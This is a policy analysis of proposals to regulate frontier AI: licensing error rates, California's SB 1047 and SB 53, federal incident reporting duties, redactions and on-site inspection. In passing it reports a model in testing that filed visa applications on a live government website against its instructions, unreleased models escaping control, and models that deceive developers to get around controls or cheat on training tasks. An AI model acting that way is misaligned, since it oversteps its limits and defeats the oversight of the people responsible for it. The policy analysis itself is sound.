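A licensing agency will sometimes make mistakes, and many of the models it stops may be safe. Suppose it receives 40 applications in a year, and two of the models are too dangerous to release. If its review stops 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, it will stop an average of about four safe models and fewer than two dangerous ones.

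On average, the agency stops 1.6 of the two dangerous models and 3.8 of the 38 safe ones. About 70 per cent of the 5.4 models it stops are therefore safe, even though the review correctly approves 90 per cent of the safe models, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The agency also approves an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year, or about two over five such years.

| Type of review | Dangerous models stopped, of 2 | Safe models stopped, of 38 | Share of stopped models that are safe |
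|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly stops 10% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Stricter officials, same tests: 95% and 25% | 1.9 | 9.5 | 83% |
| Fewer false alarms: 80% and 2% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Better in both respects: 95% and 2% | 1.9 | 0.8 | 29% |

With the same tests, officials can catch more dangerous models only by being stricter with every model. In the second row, they approve 0.1 dangerous models a year but also stop a quarter of the safe ones. With better tests, shown in the last row, the agency catches as many dangerous models while stopping less than one safe model a year.

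Licensing can be worthwhile even if most of the models it refuses are safe. In the original example, the agency delays 3.8 safe models to stop 1.6 dangerous ones. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews and the wait for approved models, this is worthwhile if an average dangerous release would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a safe model. The ratio is easily large enough if the danger is a pandemic and the agency can correct a mistake within three months, but it may not be if the danger is a modest rise in online fraud.

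The same numbers help assess thezvi's complaint about appeals. Suppose every refused developer gets a second review that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it. The number of safe models still blocked falls from 3.8 to about 0.4, but the number of dangerous models released rises from 0.4 to about 0.7. An appeal would add less risk if the second panel had to run new tests and find positive evidence that the first had been wrong.

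### Immature tests and limited staff

Unlike in the example, the agency might not know its error rates, because researchers have no agreed list of dangerous models to check a test against. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate even cyber, biological and nuclear abilities, and that measures of loss of control and AI self-improvement are less developed still. An official who refused a licence over loss of control or self-improvement would struggle to defend the decision in court, and an approval might give the public false confidence.

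Supporters can reply that a legal requirement would speed up the science. Drug companies run large trials mainly because the FDA demands them, and AI developers might share better evidence if a release depended on it. This argument is more convincing for biological and cyber risks, where testers can at least compare what people achieve with and without a model. For loss of control, an agency could first require tests and publish the results, and later make approval depend on them. The 2024 Senate bill would have allowed only a year to design its test and rubrics, which seems optimistic for the risks that are harder to test.

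Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, assess licensing along with disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that proposals are often poorly matched to the harm they are supposed to prevent and technically or institutionally infeasible. Regulatory aims can also conflict. For example, a rule that improves safety may reduce competition. On this view, Congress should decide exactly which harm a licence would prevent before requiring one.

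Their criticism applies most strongly to broad schemes such as the 2023 framework, which put general-purpose models and facial recognition under the same licence. It applies less to a bill that covers only a handful of developers and five kinds of threat. But even a narrow scheme would need many specialists. If 40 applications arrived evenly over a year and each took 90 days, about ten would be open at any time. With ten people on each, the agency would need 100 reviewers, while CAISI's present budget would pay for roughly 60 employees in total. Private verifiers, as in the MONITOR Act, would reduce that burden but introduce conflicts of interest.

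### Delay

A 90-day review is short for drug regulation but very long for AI. At the pace of Google's two announcements in October, a second model could have entered review under the 2024 Senate bill with more than two months left in the first model's review. Forty such reviews would add up to almost ten years of combined delay across all the models, most of them safe. Reviews would also delay the benefits, including better tools for finding security flaws before criminals do.

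An agency could shorten the wait by starting its tests while the developer is still running its own. It could also examine small updates less thoroughly. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and the Center for AI Policy's short form would serve a similar purpose for low-risk systems. But a small update can matter a great deal, for instance by giving an existing model the ability to work alone for days. Thresholds based on measured abilities would catch such updates better than those based on how much of the model changed.

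Some delay would be useful in itself. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software, waiting a few weeks gives companies time to repair them. This argument supports a short, fixed delay better than an open-ended one, and it holds only if the agency gives defenders access to the model in the meantime.

### The wrong target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments can't keep dangerous AI out of circulation by controlling who builds it. The cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling, so more people can do it without a licence, and enforcing the rule would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of computing. They preferred to strengthen defences where attackers do harm, and warned that relying on a few licensed models could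 leave many products with the same weaknesses.

The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading models in hacking ability, so licensing American developers would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

But licensing could reveal a new ability early, when only one or two companies have it, so that hospitals and software makers know what to prepare for. Licensing is therefore more compatible with stronger defences than the 2023 essay suggests. The two authors still put defences first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they called societal resilience the most neglected protection against AI risks. They also took seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and called for institutional reform. Outside defences can often protect an attacker's target whoever built the model,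 but it is less clear what they could do about a model that escaped from its developer before release.

### Free speech

When the Center for AI Policy published its bill, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", as quoted by thezvi. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that blocks speech in advance. American courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional and treat them with more suspicion than penalties imposed after the speech.

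The objection has some support in earlier cases about computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but gave the government more freedom to regulate what code does when a computer runs it.

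A frontier model fits neither case neatly. Few people read its weights as a message, and the state can plainly forbid an agent from breaking into a computer. But a model also produces essays, explanations and political arguments. If officials refused a licence because the model would explain how to culture a virus, they would be objecting to the content of its answers. The government would then probably have to show that it had a compelling reason and that a narrower restriction would not be enough. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling reason, but proving that a particular model would cause them could be difficult.

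Congress could make a licence easier to defend by adopting the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly and justify any refusal, and a judge had to review the decision promptly. A court that applied those rules to AI would look closely at a 90-day review followed by a 90-day appeal within the same department. It would also be wary of the model bill's score for an applicant's reputation, because vague criteria let officials punish companies whose views they dislike.

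The Senate bill's short list of weapons and cyber risks would help here, as would a power to impose conditions. The government would have trouble justifying a ban on a whole model if restricting virus-design answers to vetted laboratories would remove the danger.

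## California's Frontier Model Division and its removal from SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature came close to creating a dedicated regulator for frontier AI, though without licensing power. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. The bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division to receive safety filings from developers and write guidance for them. Wiener removed the division from the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill in September.

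### What the February bill gave the division

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have put the division in the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computer projects. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it would have to certify this to the division under penalty of perjury and explain why. If it couldn't, it would have to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and give the division a copy. It would also have to file a certification every year, signed by its chief technology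 officer or someone more senior, describing the model's dangerous abilities and the risk that the protocol would fail. All covered developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The division would have reviewed the annual certifications and published a summary of its findings, along with anonymised incident reports. It could have accredited private firms to certify that developers followed its standards. It would have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when AI might justify declaring a state of emergency. The division could have charged fees to cover its reasonable costs, but could have spent the money only after the legislature appropriated it.

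A developer that had not ruled out hazardous capabilities would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included any relevant guidance the division issued. The division could therefore have issued guidance that was close to binding for the riskiest models.

The Frontier Model Division could not license models, refuse permission to train or release them, test them, inspect companies or issue fines. The bill forbade developers to release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk, but they would have judged the risk themselves, and some certifications weren't due until 30 days after release. If the division suspected a violation, it could only advise the attorney general, who would have had to sue before a court could impose a penalty. For a first violation, the penalty could be up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. The court could have ordered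 the developer to delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The move to the Government Operations Agency

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) moved the division from the Department of Technology to the department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three of the board's five members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The leaders of the two houses would appoint the other two.

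The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a board because it was giving the division more power. From 2027, the division could change the computing threshold and so decide which models the law covered. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before releasing a model. The committee hoped that a board with varied members would keep this work "fair and free of bias".

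The certificate was the closest SB 1047 came to licensing, although private auditors would have issued it. It stayed in the bill for about two weeks. The 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced it with an annual audit and left the division to advise on how to conduct one. By then, developers also only had to "consider" the division's safety guidance, not implement it.

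The division's power over the threshold was also limited, because the law would have covered a newly trained model only if the computing cost more than $100 million, and the division could not change that figure. If a chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, and training with 10²⁵ about $14 million. The division could have lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, but at that price a new model of that size would still have been exempt.

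### Who wanted the division removed

The bill next went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what legislation will cost. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, offering to support the bill if she accepted a long list of amendments, including one to eliminate the division.

Anthropic argued mainly that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. A division with a broad mandate and no experience of building frontier models might therefore require the wrong things. Anthropic also warned that the division's "opinions or political agenda" could lead it to harm start-ups and independent developers. The company proposed that developers write and publish their own protocols, that the state punish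 them for lying about these, and that courts consider the quality of a protocol if a catastrophe occurred. The state would not need a division because it would have no official standards to enforce.

Anthropic's suggested amendments relied heavily on liability. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, thought the effect of liability depended largely on the order in which disasters happened. Lawsuits could push developers to improve before a much larger disaster if the early ones were large but still within a company's means to pay for, but not if the largest came first.

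Other companies mostly criticized the bill as a whole. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Meta vice president Rob Sherman complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). This was a fair criticism of the bill's timing but a weak reason to remove the division, since writing standards was one of the division's jobs.

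Some members of Congress also had serious concerns about the bill, which they expressed in a letter to Newsom on 15 August, before the committee acted that day. Four days later, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they welcomed the amendments, which included removing the division, but said that "substantial problems" remained.

### The August amendments

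Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". He said its three most important tasks would pass to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. According to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener called the amendments "very reasonable" and said he thought they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Supporters also pointed out that the bill had always given enforcement to the attorney general.

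The table follows the division's main powers from the first text to the one that the California Legislature (2024) sent to the governor.

| Power or duty | February 2024 | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive safety certifications | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Receive incident reports within 72 hours | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Write safety guidance | Division | Division | Government Operations Agency, with board approval |
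| Change the computing threshold | Nobody | Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with board approval, from 2027 |
| Oversee auditors | Division, by voluntary accreditation | Division, by advice only | Government Operations Agency, by binding rules |
| Publish findings from certifications | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Publish anonymised incident reports | Division | Division | Nobody |
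| Advise the attorney general on violations | Division | Division | Nobody |
| Charge developers fees | Division | Division | Nobody |

The state would also have lost the division's guidance on AI emergencies and its committee to advise the governor on them. But the public would have gained access to developers' safety protocols and audit reports, which the amended bill required developers to publish with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The attorney general could ask for the full versions. Annual audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, although the agency had until January 2027 to write the rules for them.

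The amended bill kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. The new seats were for experts on AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No member, including the one in the industry seat, could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could remove them at will, and the governor appointed five of the nine. The board could approve or reject the agency's rules and guidance, but it no longer had a specialist division working under it.

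Anthropic had also asked Wiener to remove the references to perjury. Under the July text, an executive who knowingly signed a false certification could have been prosecuted for perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The August amendments turned certifications into "statements of compliance" without that penalty. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that lying to the authorities would bring only civil penalties.

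The final text was weaker. Its main fine on developers was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and it applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose false statement was discovered before then would apparently not have faced this fine. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, and Calvin notes that existing law on false documents filed with public agencies would have applied.

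### A concession more than a saving

The documents suggest that removing the division was mainly a concession to industry. Anthropic asked for it in July, Wiener agreed three weeks later, and he and Calvin described the amendments as a response to stakeholders. Anthropic also got rid of a rule requiring uniform public prices for AI models and computing.

Wiener did not give Anthropic everything it wanted. The company had asked for 15 days to report incidents, but the deadline stayed at 72 hours. It had also wanted the Government Operations Agency to have the power to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and the bill allowed both. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between its original form and the company's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It still worried that some of the division's powers had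 moved to another agency.

There is less evidence that removing the division would have saved much money. Cost was a concern because California was closing a budget gap of tens of billions of dollars. In May the Senate Appropriations Committee had put the bill on its suspense file, where committees hold costly bills and decide on them together, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). But the division's fees were supposed to cover its costs, and the final text dropped the fees while giving much of the work to two existing offices. Legal enforcement is also expensive. A California Legislature analysis of an early version of SB 53, a much lighter law, put the state Justice Department's costs in the low millions of dollars a year.

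The final August text improved on the July text by making audit rules binding, adding expertise to the board and letting outsiders read the protocols, but it divided the remaining work less well. Under the July text, the office that wrote safety guidance would also have received the incident reports and could have learned from them. Under the final text, the Government Operations Agency would have written the guidance while the reports went to the attorney general, who was not required to share them. The agency would have had to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover, but might not have seen the best evidence. The final text also gave no one a duty to read the annual statements, a significant gap because the bill relied on what companies said about themselves.

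A small division might have served California better than either the February or the August version of the bill. Anthropic was right that officials in 2024 knew too little to prescribe detailed safety practices. That justified limiting the division's rules, as the July text had already done, but it did not justify doing without specialists who could read the filings and ask questions about them. Anthropic thought in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and by June 2026 it was proposing tests that would let the federal government block a model.

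### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, by 29 votes to 9 according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate had grown since the spring, even though the concessions had weakened the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so regulating by size could give the public a "false sense of security". He also thought a law should consider whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress and shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems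 could do.

Newsom's veto message mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but did not criticise it. He objected to the bill's choice of which models to regulate, so removing the division had not addressed his objection. A regulator with power over the threshold might have partly addressed it by adjusting the law as evidence came in. But the $100 million minimum training cost would have prevented the regulator from covering the cheap models that Newsom had in mind.

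### SB 53 and its three offices

Newsom asked a group of AI experts for advice, and in July 2025 Wiener used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September. The law requires safety frameworks and incident reports and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), protects whistleblowers. These provisions are close to what Anthropic had proposed the year before, without the special liability rule for catastrophes. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill before it passed.

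SB 53 divided the work among three existing bodies instead of creating an equivalent of the Frontier Model Division. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology advises the legislature on which developers the law should cover, but it can't change the definitions itself. The attorney general takes violators to court. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. New York later put an AI office in its financial regulator.

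As a result, nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their own frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Large developers must send the emergency office quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is friendlier to the law, warns that this could become a formality unless someone at the office analyses the summaries. The division's first listed duty in 2024 was to review filings and publish findings.

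In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic. They see SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. But more than a year after the law passed, they were still advising the state on basic matters such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports officials should handle first. They also conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This partly supports ARI, since verification is the less developed half of the system. The state seems to be acquiring some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

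A regulator would not have prevented every failure of SB 53. Pho reported that Wiener called it a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack in the summer of 2026. If the computing threshold was the reason, SB 1047 would probably not have covered the hack either, because its final text kept the threshold at 10²⁶ operations until January 2027 and no agency could have lowered it sooner.

In September 2026, alarmed by incidents like this one, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office published the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Others have proposed a much stronger regulator than the division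 would have been. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on costs, has examined a proposed ballot measure for a state AI commission that would register companies, review planned increases in their models' capabilities, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders.

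## Registration, reports and demands for documents

California's Frontier Model Division would have worked mainly from paperwork that developers sent it, and a federal supervisor would start the same way. Developers would have to file some information unprompted, such as the names of their owners or reports of a theft, and the agency could demand other material. The proposals set out the filings in some detail but give the agency limited power to follow them up.

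Developers now report incidents to the federal government largely by choice. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that month. In their September letter, ARI and its co-signers complained that companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models.

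| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large developers, every year | None |
| Incident report | None | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Regular risk report | None | Every three months, on internal use | Every six months, published |
| Annual certification | None | None, but a yearly outside audit | Yes |
| Documents on request | Code, training data, weights, design details | Unredacted assessments and supporting material (top tier only) | Detailed security documents |
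| Recipient | Energy Secretary | Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general | Agency, which shares incident reports |
| Redaction | No provision | Allowed in published copies | Allowed in published copies |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Rises with revenue and repeat violations |

The SAFE AI Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The November announcement from the Office of Sara Jacobs gives no deadlines or penalty amounts. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so its reporting duties may come late. The MONITOR Act would make it easier to get documents, because an agency that must approve a release can withhold approval until the developer supplies them, though it has less leverage once the model is on sale.

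### What developers would file

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to build, release or run a frontier model. The Under Secretary could not refuse a complete statement. The statement would list the company's names, offices and three contacts. A private company would also have to name anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company would have to name only majority owners. Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in October, might disclose less to the Under Secretary after going public, though securities law would still require most large shareholders to be disclosed.

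New York and Illinois already have similar ownership filings, which the June draft had left out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the federal registry as a way to find out who operates at frontier scale. But a secretive start-up with no revenue would remain in the bottom tier, and so stay off the registry, however much it had spent on training.

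The registration form requires developers to identify themselves, but not to disclose their models, the computing power behind them or their plans for the next training run. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

The Under Secretary would learn more from regular reports. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify any major change within 30 days. They would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepted. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the day they released it. If they released it confidentially for security reasons, they could send the report to the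 Under Secretary and publish it later.

Anthropic would make more of this public. It recommends risk reports that let an outsider follow most of the reasoning and reach much the same conclusion about the danger as someone with full access. The reports would cover every model the company offers to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally.

It also proposes that companies certify each year that they have followed their safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Certification makes it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about a failure, but it can only confirm that a company followed rules it wrote itself. The FRONTIER Act relies on an annual outside audit instead. The Act's ban on knowingly false statements covers reports on new models but not incident reports or quarterly summaries. For those, prosecutors would have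 to use the general federal law against lying to the government.

### What the agency could demand

The Risk Evaluation Act gives officials the widest access, but they would have to know what to ask for. The U.S. Senate text defines an "adverse AI incident" but does not require developers to report one, so a company that lost control of a model could keep quiet until an official asked.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because the Under Secretary would receive incident reports but have limited means of asking about them. Developers in the top tier would have to hand over a private evaluator's unredacted assessment and the material behind it, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time. For smaller frontier developers, the Under Secretary could require extra details in incident reports, but would first have to write a regulation.

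If a developer below the top tier reported that someone switched off a security alarm shortly before an incident, an official would want to see the system logs and talk to whoever did it. The bill's reporting provisions include no right to do either, and the sponsors' summary from the Office of Lori Trahan lists no power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. The attorney general could sue and obtain evidence through the court, but would first have to allege a violation, which makes this enforcement rather than supervision.

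Anthropic's framework would let the agency ask for detailed documentation of a company's security. Developers would also have to tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses penetration tests had found and whether the developers had fixed them. In these tests, hired specialists try to break in as an attacker would. The framework doesn't propose a subpoena power.

Congress has already dealt with this problem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, CISA can ask a company for information about an attack it failed to report, and can subpoena the company if it doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours. A similar clause would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act. It would be less intrusive than the Risk Evaluation Act's open-ended demands, because officials could use it only after an incident.

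### A stolen model under two proposals

Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's account to copy the weights of an unreleased model. The developer is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and trained the model with 3×10²⁶ operations. An engineer notices an odd transfer on Monday 1 March. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, investigators have good reason to believe that someone has taken the weights, and the reporting period starts under both proposals.

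| Date | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | Public framework describes how the company guards its weights | Agency also knows the kinds of weaknesses that testers found |
| Saturday 6 March | Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general have the report | No report due yet |
| Thursday 18 March | Under Secretary may already have ordered a new assessment | Agency has the report and shares it with other federal agencies and national laboratories |
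| Later | Public sees anonymised information in an annual report | Public sees the next six-monthly risk report, possibly with redactions |

The 12-day difference matters because a thief with the weights can start removing the model's safeguards immediately. Officials who knew on Saturday could begin warning likely targets. Anthropic's longer deadline gives investigators time to find out what happened, and first accounts of a break-in are often wrong. But the FRONTIER Act lets a developer amend its report, which seems better than waiting. California also allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so the largest developers will have to prepare for the shorter deadline anyway.

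If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the FRONTIER Act would also require a report to the police within 24 hours. The FBI might therefore learn of the theft on Thursday, two days before the Under Secretary, and the U.S. House text doesn't require the company or the police to notify the Under Secretary sooner.

Small changes to the facts would change who was told. If investigators could prove that the intruder had reached the weights but not that anyone had copied them, the FRONTIER Act would still require a report because it covers unauthorised access, but Anthropic's definition requires theft or malicious modification. If the amount of computing used to train the model had fallen between the two thresholds, only Anthropic's framework would cover the theft.

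If the company waited until 16 March to report the theft, it would be ten days late under the FRONTIER Act and could owe up to $10 million, less than half a day's revenue for a developer that earns $8 billion a year. The attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect the penalty. Under Anthropic's framework, the same report would be on time. For a missed deadline, Anthropic recommends penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, but it doesn't suggest a percentage. At 1 per cent, the fine for this developer would be $80 million.

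### Deciding what counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them; a catastrophic risk causes actual harm; the developer loses control of a model; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four don't require any harm. This is useful because a supervisor can learn from near misses.

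The bill doesn't define "loss of control". One company lawyer might report the visa applications as a case of a model acting on a real government website against its instructions, while another might call them the result of a badly designed test. Anthropic told the government about the episode, but under its own June framework a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The summer's hack of Hugging Face wouldn't have qualified on that ground either, though it might have under the framework's separate provision on deception. Anthropic's definition is easier to apply, but it could exclude the kind of incident that persuaded many members of Congress to act.

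Khan cites the 2022 cyber law as evidence that reportable incidents are hard to define. CISA took two years just to propose its rules. A House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have the Commerce Department set reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Consulting developers would produce more workable definitions, but it would also let them argue for excluding their most embarrassing failures. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary add to what a report must contain but gives no express power to clarify the definition of a reportable incident.

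### Who checks the redactions

When a company redacts its own report, readers can't tell whether it is hiding a real secret or an embarrassing result. The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is that the Under Secretary receives an unredacted copy. The company must also describe and justify each redaction in the published version, and keep the redacted text for five years.

The permitted reasons for redaction are still broad. They include protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could describe much of a safety framework. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge redactions in private evaluators' assessments, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for safety frameworks or reports on new models. It is also inconsistent about the annual audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy, while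 another appears to require the full version.

Anthropic's framework would allow security redactions only where publication would "materially compromise" security. An independent evaluator would read the full risk report and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. Criticism could embarrass a company into restoring a passage, but nobody could order it to. The framework also doesn't expressly require the company to send the agency an unredacted copy. Adding that requirement would be a simple improvement.

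### Keeping the secrets and reading the reports

An agency that collected information about every leading developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans for American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but it had to warn the companies that their data might have been stolen. The Risk Evaluation Act would create a greater danger, because the Energy Department could hold copies of model weights, and the bill has no rules for storing them.

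The FRONTIER Act would restrict the reports to officials with a "specific need to know", but it would also send incident reports to any state attorney general who opted in, creating more copies to protect. The bill doesn't specify whether White House staff could have a need to know. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, were already reporting informally to a White House office. White House advisers who favoured one developer could learn a lot from its rivals' quarterly risk summaries.

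Companies also worry that journalists or competitors will obtain their reports through freedom-of-information requests. Anthropic proposes exempting incident reports from these requests. The FRONTIER Act explicitly exempts evaluators' assessments but not incident reports, which would be protected only if they fell under the general exemptions for trade secrets and other confidential material. A clearer exemption might encourage companies to be candid, but the agency would still need to publish enough for outsiders to learn from the incidents.

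With ten large developers, five of them in the top tier, the Under Secretary would receive about 40 quarterly summaries, ten audits, ten assessments and ten company responses a year, or fewer than two routine documents a week. Incident reports would add to this, but a small office could read them all. Noticing what a company had left out would be much harder and would require engineers who understand its systems.

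*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the staff who study the reports separately. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may ignore those from the public. That seems backwards, since an employee who thought a company was hiding an incident would probably have to use the public channel.

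## On-site inspection and evaluators stationed inside companies

Officials who rely on filings see only what a developer chose to write down. To check it, someone from outside has to test the models, read the company's internal records and talk to its engineers. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies to do this. Anthropic has voluntarily let in a private team since October 2026, but no federal law gives officials a general right to enter a developer's premises and examine its models.

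### What an inspector would examine

Most of what matters at an AI developer is in files on servers, which may be in a data centre far from the people who run them. An inspector would spend more time at a laptop than walking around, although some checks, such as confirming who can get into a server room, must be done in person.

An evaluator who can run a model's weights on the company's machines can test the model without the filters that customers get. Training logs record how much computing each run used, so they are the best evidence of whether a model is above a legal computing threshold. They can also show a model cheating on its training tasks, which may be harder to detect in the finished version.

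Inspectors need to examine internal deployments separately from released products. A developer may run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to do programming and research. An inspector would want to know which systems those copies can change, who reviews their work and what the company did the last time a monitor raised an alarm. The hack of Hugging Face and the false visa applications both happened during testing, so an inspector who looked only at released products would have missed them.

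Security controls are easier to check, because an inspector can compare the company's policy with its systems. If a company's safety framework limits access to the weights to 50 people and the access list has 400 names, the company is not following the framework, whatever its explanation. Inspectors can also learn things from staff that nobody recorded. An engineer may know that a team skipped a test to meet a launch date, or that colleagues disagreed with the official risk assessment.

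### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that most later proposals use. With black-box access, an evaluator can only put questions to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the evaluator study the weights, follow the model's internal signals as it works and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, training data and the company's own test results. Newer proposals add interviews with staff.

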